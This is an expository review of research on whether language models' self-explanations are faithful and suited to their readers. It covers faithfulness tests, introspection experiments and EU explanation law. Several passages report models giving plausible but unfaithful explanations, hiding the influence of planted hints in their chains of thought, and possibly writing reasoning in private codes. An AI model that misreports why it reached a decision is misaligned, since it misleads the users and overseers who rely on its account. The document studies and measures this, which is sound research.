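# Faithfulness and audience fit of natural-language explanations from language models

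## What it means for an explanation to be faithful and to fit its reader

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, after which it can answer questions, sort documents, write code and, on request, explain its answers. A natural-language explanation is a free-text account of why a system gave an answer, or of why something is true. When a model gives one for its own answer, researchers call it a self-explanation.

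The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it reports what actually drove the model's decision. Its audience fit is how well it suits a given reader's knowledge, purpose and circumstances. The two are easy to confuse because language models' explanations are usually fluent and sound reasonable, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

### How a model comes to write an explanation

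Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how language models such as Claude learn their own strategies during training, rather than following a decision procedure that someone wrote by hand. A model carries out billions of calculations to produce a single word, and its developers cannot read the strategies directly from those calculations.

When a user asks "why did you say that?", the model has no record of how it produced its answer, so it predicts more words. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the model generates an explanation by running the same program again, without looking back over the process that produced the answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may well improve the answer, Sarkar says, but the explanation still isn't grounded in that process.

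The argument depends on the model being unable to draw on information about its earlier computation while it writes the explanation. Researchers use the term privileged access for information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Experiments can test whether models have privileged access, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report evidence that they have a modest amount.

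The order of writing matters too. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer is fixed. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the difference as a matter of what depends on what. Call the input $x$, the answer $y$, the post-hoc explanation $z$ and the chain of thought $r$. In the post-hoc case the model draws

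$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y),$$

and with a chain of thought it draws

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, r).$$

A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer and so cannot have influenced it, but it may still correctly describe what did. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model conditions on it when answering. However, Sun notes that even a coherent chain of thought may be a rationalisation of an answer that other factors determined.

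Most users never see the raw chain of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary of it. Summarizing can introduce errors, and even an accurate summary of a misleading chain of thought is still misleading.

### One verdict, four explanations

An example from Mayne and colleagues illustrates the distinctions. A model judges whether each of two patients has heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, and the model gives different answers.

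A profile with the kind of detail found in their dataset might describe a man in his forties with chest pain unlike typical heart pain, normal blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure, a normal resting heart trace, and a flat "ST segment" (one stretch of that trace). Suppose the model predicts "no heart disease" for him, but predicts "heart disease" when his age is changed to 65 and everything else stays the same. The changed profile is a counterfactual input, an altered version of an input used to see whether the model's answer changes. Since only age changed, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. The explanation may also mention other factors, because this one comparison can't rule out that, for example, the model gives more weight to a flat ST segment in an older man.

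Here are four explanations, invented for illustration, that the model might give the older patient.

| | Suited to the patient | Not suited to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Your age tipped the result. A man in his forties with the same test results would have got a 'no'." | "Positive at 65, negative at 40–50, with non-anginal pain, flat ST segment and normotension held constant." |
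| **Unfaithful** | "Your chest pain decided it. Pain like that can be a sign of heart trouble, whatever your age." | "Flat ST segment, consistent with myocardial ischaemia, determined the positive classification irrespective of age." |

The chest-pain explanation is clear and medically sensible, and the patient has no reason to doubt it. Only someone who knows that a younger man with the same pain got the opposite verdict can tell that it misreports the decision. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it seems convincing or reasonable to people, whether or not it is faithful. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility in much the same way and separates it from correctness as well.

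Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. The practical concern is reliance, which is how often people follow a model's answer. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones, but a persuasive explanation could make them more likely to follow both.

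Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose later tests find that the older man's heart is healthy. The model's verdict was wrong, but "your age tipped the result" is still as faithful as before, because the model did rely on his age. The ST-segment explanation is unfaithful even though its cardiology is reasonable, because the model didn't reach its decision that way.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives these properties separate names. "Decision accuracy" is whether the system's judgement is right, "explanation accuracy" is whether the explanation reflects the system's process, and an explanation is "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it. To illustrate the last, the report describes a neuroscience professor who explains one finding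 in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and very differently to friends and parents. Similarly, the explanation about normotension doesn't suit the patient but might be exactly what a cardiologist checking the model wants.

The properties affect one another. A detailed account may capture the system's process but confuse the reader, as Phillips and colleagues note, while a short one is easy to follow but leaves out much of the process. The table's label of "suited" is also too generous to the chest-pain explanation. Its wording suits the patient, but if he wants to know why the program flagged him, perhaps to dispute the result, the explanation fails his purpose. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, although a faithful one may still be too technical to act on.

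Under Mayne and colleagues' working definition, an explanation is faithful if reading it helps people or programs better predict the model's answers to similar cases. Simulatability is the general term for how well an observer can predict a model's answers on other inputs, often after reading its explanation. In the heart disease example, someone who reads that age tipped the result will correctly expect a "no" for the younger man, while someone who reads that chest pain decided it, whatever the age, will wrongly expect a "yes". The definition is useful because researchers can count correct and incorrect predictions. It is also narrower than the everyday idea of reporting a reasoning process, since a text might support good predictions without describing the model's computation.

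### What the explanation is about

All four explanations concern the model's own decision, and that is the only case in which faithfulness to the model is at issue.

Now suppose the hospital uses a separate statistical program to score patients, and the language model only writes the letter. The language model played no part in the verdict, so it has no reasons for the verdict that the letter could reveal. It typically works from a feature attribution, a set of numbers measuring how much each part of the input contributed to an output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, estimates what each feature adds when combined with different sets of the other features.

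To be faithful, the letter must be accurate about the scoring program, so it can fail by misstating the numbers or by relying on numbers that describe the program inaccurately. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can over-interpret such output, leave things out or invent causal claims when putting it into words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) makes the same distinction in another branch of medicine, contrasting its own design, where a language model narrates a separate attribution method, with earlier work in which the predicting model explained itself. Audience fit still requires that the patient understand the letter.

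The patient might instead ask why heart disease becomes more common with age. That question is about the world, so the answer should be correct and suit the person asking, and the model's inner workings are irrelevant. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) similarly distinguishes datasets that explain labels people have assigned from those that explain observed events. One of its examples of the latter is a factual claim about separating an egg, that squeezing a plastic bottle, pressing it against the yolk and letting go creates suction that lifts the yolk out.

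In practice, the cases are hard to tell apart. When asked why it said "heart disease", a model may reply that arteries stiffen with age. That could be correct physiology without showing whether the patient's age affected the model's answer.

### From human-written explanations to the reader's situation

Much of the early work on natural-language explanations began with explanations written by people. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) took an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and paid crowd workers to explain why each label was right. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", labelled a contradiction, a worker wrote that holding a stick implies using hands. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*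 (2023) calls the dataset the first significant step towards explainable systems for this task.

Camburu and colleagues then trained networks to produce explanations either before or after predicting a label. A network that predicted first got about 84% of labels right. In a hand-checked sample, they judged roughly 35% of its explanations correct where the label was right. Their best network that explained first and then predicted from the explanation alone was about two percentage points less accurate on labels, but they judged about 64% of its explanations correct by the same measure. They took this as a reason for more trust that its correct labels came for the right reasons. However, they checked only whether each explanation justified the label, without comparing it with what had happened inside the network.

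Other researchers built similar collections, and in 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations, including some that only highlight words in the input. People used these datasets to train models to explain themselves and to evaluate the explanations the models produced. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, doubted that they were suited to these uses. Some e-SNLI explanations merely repeat the second sentence. Everyday explanations always leave steps out, and psychologists have long found that people can be badly wrong about how they reached a judgement. One might also object that even a perfect human explanation only explains why a label is right, while a model may have picked that label for some other reason.

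Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already given the standard description of the gap between faithfulness and plausibility. They complained that many authors conflated the two. A text generator that learns from human explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations that aren't guaranteed to be faithful. They imagined what may be the worst case, in which a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning.

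Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also advised against marking explanations against the right answers, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. They identified three assumptions behind the existing tests and urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information.

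*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this vocabulary, including both the distinction and the idea of degrees. It examines a technique in which one component turns a model's internal activity into text and another tries to rebuild the activity from that text. The paper describes how the rebuilding could succeed even if the text had become a private code that carried the information perfectly but meant nothing to a human reader.

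Wiegreffe and Marasović quote a description of explanation as "*someone* explains *something* to *someone*", but researchers studying natural-language explanations paid little attention to the person receiving the explanation. In *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier work for treating an explanation's quality as independent of its audience. They proposed judging explanations by the reader's situation, and tried out prompts for busy readers and for readers who want detail.

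One paper opens with the example of a customer who searches an online shop for a bike and is offered a helmet. A shopper in a hurry may need only "A helmet makes riding bicycles safer". A careful one may prefer a longer answer, which in the paper's example cites Californian rules requiring riders under 18 to wear a helmet. Either answer could be accurate about helmets and suit its reader, but neither explains why the shop's software offered the helmet.

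## Arguments about what can be tested and what readers are owed

Nobody can directly check an explanation against a model's true reasons, so every test of faithfulness relies on an assumption about how those reasons affect the model's behavior.

### Three assumptions beneath the tests

When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use by 2020, they found three such assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. An explanation is also unfaithful if someone following it would make different predictions from the model.

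The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives quite different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that the model answers the same way.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently to the model's answer. Researchers who rely on this assumption delete the words an explanation ranks as most important and expect the answer to change, or delete the lowest-ranked words and expect the answer to stay the same.

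Taken literally, the model assumption is false, since a program that multiplies by repeated addition will always agree with one that looks up the answer in a table. Jacovi and Goldberg left the merits of the assumptions for later discussion and said they didn't necessarily endorse linearity. They also noted that such assumptions are better for catching unfaithful explanations than for certifying faithful ones, because one pair of inputs can disprove faithfulness, while proving it would mean checking an enormous number of pairs. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a pair that disproves it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular neighbourhood of inputs.

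### Do the assumptions survive in language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models, for different reasons.

They object to the model assumption because a language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. Repeated sampling largely deals with this. A researcher can run each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears, or read the probabilities that an open model assigns to the possible answers, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) did. Sampling doesn't make the assumption true, because two models with identical answer frequencies might still compute their answers differently, but that problem would exist without randomness.

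Sensitivity to wording complicates the prediction assumption. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a researcher who inserts a word may attribute a changed answer to the word's meaning when almost any edit would have changed it. Researchers can measure how often harmless edits change the answer and count only changes beyond that rate. They can also use better inputs. Siegel and colleagues had a language model screen their inserted words and kept the most sensible fifth, though they concede that some incoherent sentences got through. But if removing the comma did change the answer, the comma was a cause, and an explanation that cites only medical reasons leaves it out.

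Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against linearity by pointing out that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. They acknowledge that this can also be evidence against an explanation that attributed the prediction to the removed words. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, because a text may contain more evidence than the model needs. A model will probably still classify a film review containing both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" as negative if one of those words is removed, even though both contribute. Sampling doesn't reduce this problem. Changing words in combination helps, as does replacing them instead of deleting them, but machine-written replacements may introduce patterns that influence the model's prediction.

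The objections most weaken tests that delete words. They weaken a test that makes a natural edit and compares answer frequencies before and after much less, because it doesn't require the parts of an input to act independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't suit self-explanations and propose judging explanations by the actions they support. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still need some test of faithfulness.

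### Naming the cause and being the cause

Siegel and colleagues separate two properties that researchers had studied under one name. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. It has causal faithfulness if it does this and the answer also depends on the generated text. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses "causal faithfulness" for the dependence alone.

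Only text written before the answer can be causally faithful. A post-hoc explanation can still have explanatory faithfulness, just as an investigator's report can correctly explain a plane crash without having played any part in it. But nothing guarantees that a post-hoc explanation is correct, so someone has to check it by other means.

Even when a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the text may not faithfully explain how the model reached that answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model writing a chain of thought to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. That person would write whatever helped with the next step, perhaps in private shorthand, and leave most of the thinking off the board.

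Their worked example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. It starts with $C_0 = 1$ and continues by the rule

$$C_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i},$$

so that $C_5 = 1\cdot14+1\cdot5+2\cdot2+5\cdot1+14\cdot1 = 42$. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 uses every earlier number to get the last one. Change the 14 and the answer changes. Yet the list doesn't tell a reader what the rule is. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtract ten from each number before using it. It would get the right answer, and anyone who took its written steps at face value would be wrong about all of them.

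The example shows that text can drive an answer without explaining it, but not that language models write in private codes. Levy and colleagues say flatly that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but most of the findings they cite concern omissions and mismatches in particular settings. Those findings support the weaker claim that reasoning text is not reliably faithful.

Siegel and colleagues give another reason to measure the two properties separately. As models improve, they may solve more problems without written reasoning. A test of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning would then give a low score even to text that correctly describes how the model decided.

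### The self-consistency critique

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency, because they edit an input and check whether the model's answers and explanations still fit together. A faithful model would be consistent, but a consistent model might produce its answers and its explanations through unrelated internal processes. Consistent results may also mean only that nobody has yet found the edit that exposes the inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such tests to a long police interrogation and say they want a lie detector instead.

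They support this by running existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For one Llama 2 model on the e-SNLI sentence pairs, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. On several tests GPT-2, a small older model, scored almost exactly 0% or 100% because the edits did not change its answers.

The spread is less damning because the tests measure different properties, so their results should differ. The 65% came from a test of post-hoc explanations and the 1% from a test of chains of thought, while some of the other tests measure whether the answer depends on the text at all. A single "faithfulness score" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

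Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which parts of the input the model used for its answer with which parts it used for its explanation. It relies on Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP. Let $v(S)$ be the probability the model gives to an output word when it sees only the set $S$ of input tokens (words or pieces of words). With $N$ tokens in all, the Shapley value of token $j$ is

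$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

the average difference that token $j$ makes when it joins the others. There are too many sets to try them all, so the method samples some. It then divides each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, which gives each token a share between −1 and 1, and averages the shares over all the words of the output. This gives one list of shares for the answer, $c^A$, and one for the explanation, $c^E$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

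$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{c^A\cdot c^E}{\lVert c^A\rVert\,\lVert c^E\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation drew on the input in the same proportions. Suppose age, chest pain and heart trace in the heart disease example have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the answer, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the explanation. The score is then about 0.26.

In the experiments, no model averaged above 0.35 on any task. Chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the untuned versions, and model size made no clear difference.

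CC-SHAP needs no edited inputs and gives a graded result, but it has the serious weakness of measuring which input words the model used in writing the explanation while ignoring what the explanation says about them. The sentence "your age played no part" probably draws heavily on the patient's age, so if age in fact decided the verdict, the false sentence could still get a high score. Parcalabescu and Frank report that scores barely change between runs even when the model writes a different explanation. They count this as robustness, but it would be a fault if the explanations gave different causes for the verdict. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness.

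Siegel and colleagues have a good reply to the critique as a whole. If changing an input changes the model's answers, the model's reasoning depends on that input, and we can know this without looking inside the model. A test can check whether the explanation includes this dependence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* mentions a compatible philosophical view, that a causal explanation consists of claims about what would happen if things were different. For example, "Your age tipped the result" implies that a younger man would get another verdict, which anyone can check by running the model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses this idea to define faithfulness as the match between each concept's measured effect on the answer and the effect that the explanations imply. Mayne and colleagues similarly judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model.

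Siegel and colleagues add that examining a model's internal activity is not guaranteed to solve the problem. One method searched this activity for signs that the model had given an answer it internally represented as false, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

The critique still holds for explanations that describe a procedure. If a model writes that it first considered the heart trace and then ruled out anxiety, tests on inputs and outputs can show that both mattered, but not that the model took those steps in that order. Sun (2026) still regards validating faithfulness tests as an open problem.

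### Can a model see its own computation?

If Sarkar is right that models cannot explain themselves, most of this testing is unnecessary. A model without access to what produced its answer can explain that answer correctly only by inference or luck.

According to Levy and colleagues, only the text persists from one word to the next, but the model rebuilds the same internal states for the earlier text every time it adds a word. The states that led to the answer are therefore available again while the model writes its explanation. Only experiments can show whether it uses them, so it is too strong to say that it cannot.

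In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A woman who learns she has a fever by reading a thermometer that someone used on her while she slept isn't introspecting, because anyone could have read it.

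They applied the standard to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Four models wrote sentences and judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the setting. But temperature is a poor test case for explanations, because software normally applies it after the network has done its calculations, so the model may have nothing to detect. Mayne and colleagues' evidence of modest privileged access concerns a different kind of information, such as which symptom influenced a diagnosis.

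A more direct approach is to intervene inside the model. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Models often chose that option but rarely mentioned the expert's choice in their explanations. This omission is weak evidence about whether the sentence affected the explanation, because it could have done so without being mentioned. Eftekharizadeh therefore altered the trace the sentence had left inside the model, kept the answer fixed, and measured whether the explanation changed.

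This needs a careful control, because almost any interference changes something. In the model with the largest effect, an alteration built the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect. When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh treats the result as "not established", because the model might be using some other internal route. Well-controlled positive results could therefore refute Sarkar's argument, but no number of failures would prove it.

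### Explanation as an answer to someone's question

Even if the tests worked perfectly, people would want more from an explanation than faithfulness, and they can also benefit from explanations that are not faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with the program's reasoning.

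Philosophers have long treated explaining as something one person does for another. Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" sets out maxims that cooperative speakers follow: say as much as the purpose requires and no more, say only what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, so they infer more than the words state. For example, a patient who asks why a program flagged him and is told only about his chest pain will conclude that the pain was the reason.

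Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) defines explaining something as trying to make it understandable to someone by giving them a correct answer to their question. The definition therefore includes the audience, but satisfying them is not enough, because the answer must also be correct.

Tim Miller brought this tradition to AI in a 2019 review of work in philosophy and the social sciences. He found that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and that they expect one or two causes picked from many. An answer to "Why me and not the younger man?" should mention the patient's age, but an answer to "Why heart disease and not anxiety?" may need to mention something else, even though the decision is the same.

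*Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019) describes two practical cases. An ecology professor struggled to follow a program's explanations of how it classified leaves because they used features the professor didn't normally use. An engineering report on an oil well could say that water was unlikely nearby without being wrong if there was a little, because a small amount wouldn't affect the decision to drill.

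Strict definitions of faithfulness are hard to reconcile with adapting explanations to their readers. Herrera (2025) writes in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that a faithful explanation "avoids simplification", but also recommends metaphors and analogies for patients. The same explanation can't meet both demands in full. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, lets an explanation meet both to some extent.

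### What EU law requires

A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led the EU's highest court to consider what readers of an explanation are owed. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

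According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the information CK received indicated a particularly high credit rating, but the profile actually generated showed no creditworthiness at all. The company also told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have the scoring formula, the values it used, and a list of other scores for comparison.

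The ruling, case C-203/22, took a different approach. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The German privacy site datenschutz notizen interprets the judgment as also ruling out a detailed account of every step. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

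The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be accurate, in this case about the scoring system, and the requirement that it be concise and intelligible concerns audience fit. If a language model made the decision, its self-explanation would be easy to read but might not describe what it "actually applied". The Court's suggestion about different data is more promising, because the company could rerun the model on the changed data and report the result.

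The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a separate right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### When leaving things out becomes misreporting

An explanation can include everything and still not tell the reader which parts of the input mattered. Siegel and colleagues note that a model could pass one common test perfectly by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since it would then never fail to mention a cause.

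In Reiter's example of a lung cancer calculator, the most accurate explanation of a prediction lists every input and the result: John is a 67-year-old white man who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years, has no family history of lung cancer and is a high school graduate, and his six-year risk is 6%. Reiter thinks most people would better understand a shorter version, which says that John has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and so may develop lung cancer even though it doesn't run in his family. This version leaves out John's race, his education and the 6% figure, and the words "so" and "even though" add reasoning that wasn't part of the calculation.

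Whether that misreports the prediction depends on what John wants to know. If he is wondering whether smoking is the main problem, the short version gives him the right idea. If he is deciding whether to have a scan, the missing 6% matters, because "may develop lung cancer" could mean almost any risk. If he asks what information the calculator used, the short version misleads him, because he would reasonably conclude that the calculator did not use his race or schooling.

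A workable rule is that an omission becomes misreporting when it leads readers to a false belief about what they asked. Researchers could test for this by having readers predict how the decision would change if the facts they care about were different. The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows what the reader is asking, as with a standard letter sent to thousands of people. The Court's requirement serves as a minimum in such cases, so readers should at least be able to tell from the letter which of their data the system used.

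## Experiments that change the input or the written reasoning

In most experiments on self-explanations, a researcher runs the model on an input and records its answer, then changes something and runs the model again. If the answer is different, the researcher checks whether the new explanation mentions the change.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, applied this procedure to T5-base, a small language model they had trained to label examples and explain the labels. One caption described a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The model judged that the caption neither implied nor contradicted "A tall person in a suit", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". The new label is sensible because the man's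 suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

To find words like "blue", the researchers trained a second model to propose short insertions that might change the first model's label. It could try four candidates at each of four places in the text. For roughly half or more of the test examples, it found an insertion that changed the answer. On the e-SNLI sentence pairs, the explanation then did not mention the inserted words in 41–53% of cases, depending on the setup of the explaining model. On two sets of commonsense questions, the figures were 67–80% and 75–86%. In a hand check of 800 examples, no explanation had merely paraphrased the insertion.

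Atanasova and colleagues stress that these percentages don't estimate how often the model's explanations are unfaithful in general, because the team searched for words that would change the answer. They also concede that an inserted word might work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text, but they still expect the explanation to mention the word. That seems right if the reader wants to know why the model gave this answer instead of its earlier one.

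An omission found in this way is good evidence against an explanation, but passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg noted of such tests in general. An explanation that mentions "blue" may leave out other things that mattered just as much.

Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from models' explanations. One model had said that a caption didn't settle whether some people were having a chat, and explained: "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it "People are talking" as the caption and "They are having a chat" as the statement. If the explanation were faithful, the model should again have said that the caption didn't settle whether the statement was true, but it said that the caption implied the statement. When the task was to pick which of two sentences defies common sense, up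 to 40% of explanations failed a similar test.

### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the insertion test by repeating its whole input, and Siegel and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 models that imitated human-written explanations. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, the largest model's explanations omitted only 24% of the insertions that changed its answer, compared with 29% on e-SNLI. But its ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned harmless insertions nearly as often as influential ones, and a reader could learn little from them about which words mattered.

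The remedy is to also count insertions that don't change the model's answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training signal. In its example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and a model might say that Jordan did so to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer, perhaps to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave "secretly" out.

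Siegel and colleagues' Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, measures how closely explanations follow this pattern. For each insertion they compare the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that the model gives to the possible answers before and after:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The shift in the model's probabilities is 0 if they don't change and 1 if the model goes from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. For instance, when one model judged whether some horses were scrawny, inserting the word "joyous" to describe them shifted its probabilities by 0.7. The CCT is the correlation, across many insertions, between the size of this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The largest Llama 2 model scored 0.41 on e-SNLI but only 0.08 on ECQA, reversing the order that the omission rates had suggested.

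Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the same researchers therefore proposed the Phi-CCT, which records only whether the top answer changed. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer changed** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Answer stayed the same** | 24 | 56 | 80 |

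The original insertion test uses only the top row, where the explanations mention 12 of 20 insertions, or 60%. The Phi-CCT multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi=\frac{12\times56-8\times24}{\sqrt{20\times80\times36\times64}}=\frac{480}{1920}=0.25.$$

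A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the insertions that changed the answer. At 0.25, a mention is a real but weak sign that a word mattered. Suppose another model mentions 60% of all insertions whether they matter or not, which means 12 of the 20 that changed the answer and 48 of the 80 that didn't. The original test gives it the same 60%, but its Phi-CCT is zero because the numerator is $12\times32-8\times48=0$.

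The Phi-CCT loses little information by ignoring the probabilities. Across the settings in *Verbosity Tradeoffs*, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original test.

### Scale and length across 75 models

*Verbosity Tradeoffs* covers 75 models from 13 families, 41 of them trained to follow instructions. The researchers made 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets, keeping only the 5% of candidates that another model judged most natural. In one odd result, Qwen 2.5 72B gave a probability near 100% that a caption left open whether an old man sweeping the ground was outdoors. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe a building in the caption, the model gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention the building's colour.

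Within each family, the larger models were more faithful, and models that answered more questions correctly also scored higher on every measure. The effect of explanation length is harder to interpret. Qwen 2.5 72B scored better on both the CCT and the Phi-CCT when the researchers asked for concise explanations rather than comprehensive ones, partly because the insertions rarely changed its answers. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them did, so nearly all the extra inserted words that a longer explanation mentions are ones that had no effect on the answer.

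In the example above, the Phi-CCT would fall from 0.25 to about 0.065 if only 1% of insertions changed the answer. The explanations would still mention 60% of influential insertions and 30% of harmless ones, so they would be just as informative about any given word.

The researchers' solution, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on how common influential insertions are. They ask each model for explanations at five levels of detail and plot how often it mentions influential words against how often it mentions harmless ones. The score is the area under the resulting curve, where 0.5 means that mentions carry no information and 1 is perfect. The model in the example would get 0.65 from its single level of detail, whether 20% or 1% of insertions changed its answer. Larger models do better on this measure too, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the trend with size.

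The result may still not reflect self-knowledge. On simple commonsense tasks, a good model probably relies on the same considerations as a person, so an explanation that merely sounds human will often be right. The paper raises this possibility and warns that the result may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the model's real reasons. The scoring is also crude because it looks for the inserted word in the explanation, so it counts "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention but misses synonyms. And if a text already contains one sufficient reason for an answer, inserting another will barely change the model's output, even if the model would rely on either one alone.

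### Planted hints

A model would rarely have reason to hide the influence of an inserted adjective, so researchers have also planted hints that it ought not to follow. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding suggested answers to prompts, or arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the answers formed a pattern. Models followed these cues and wrote chains of thought that never mentioned them.

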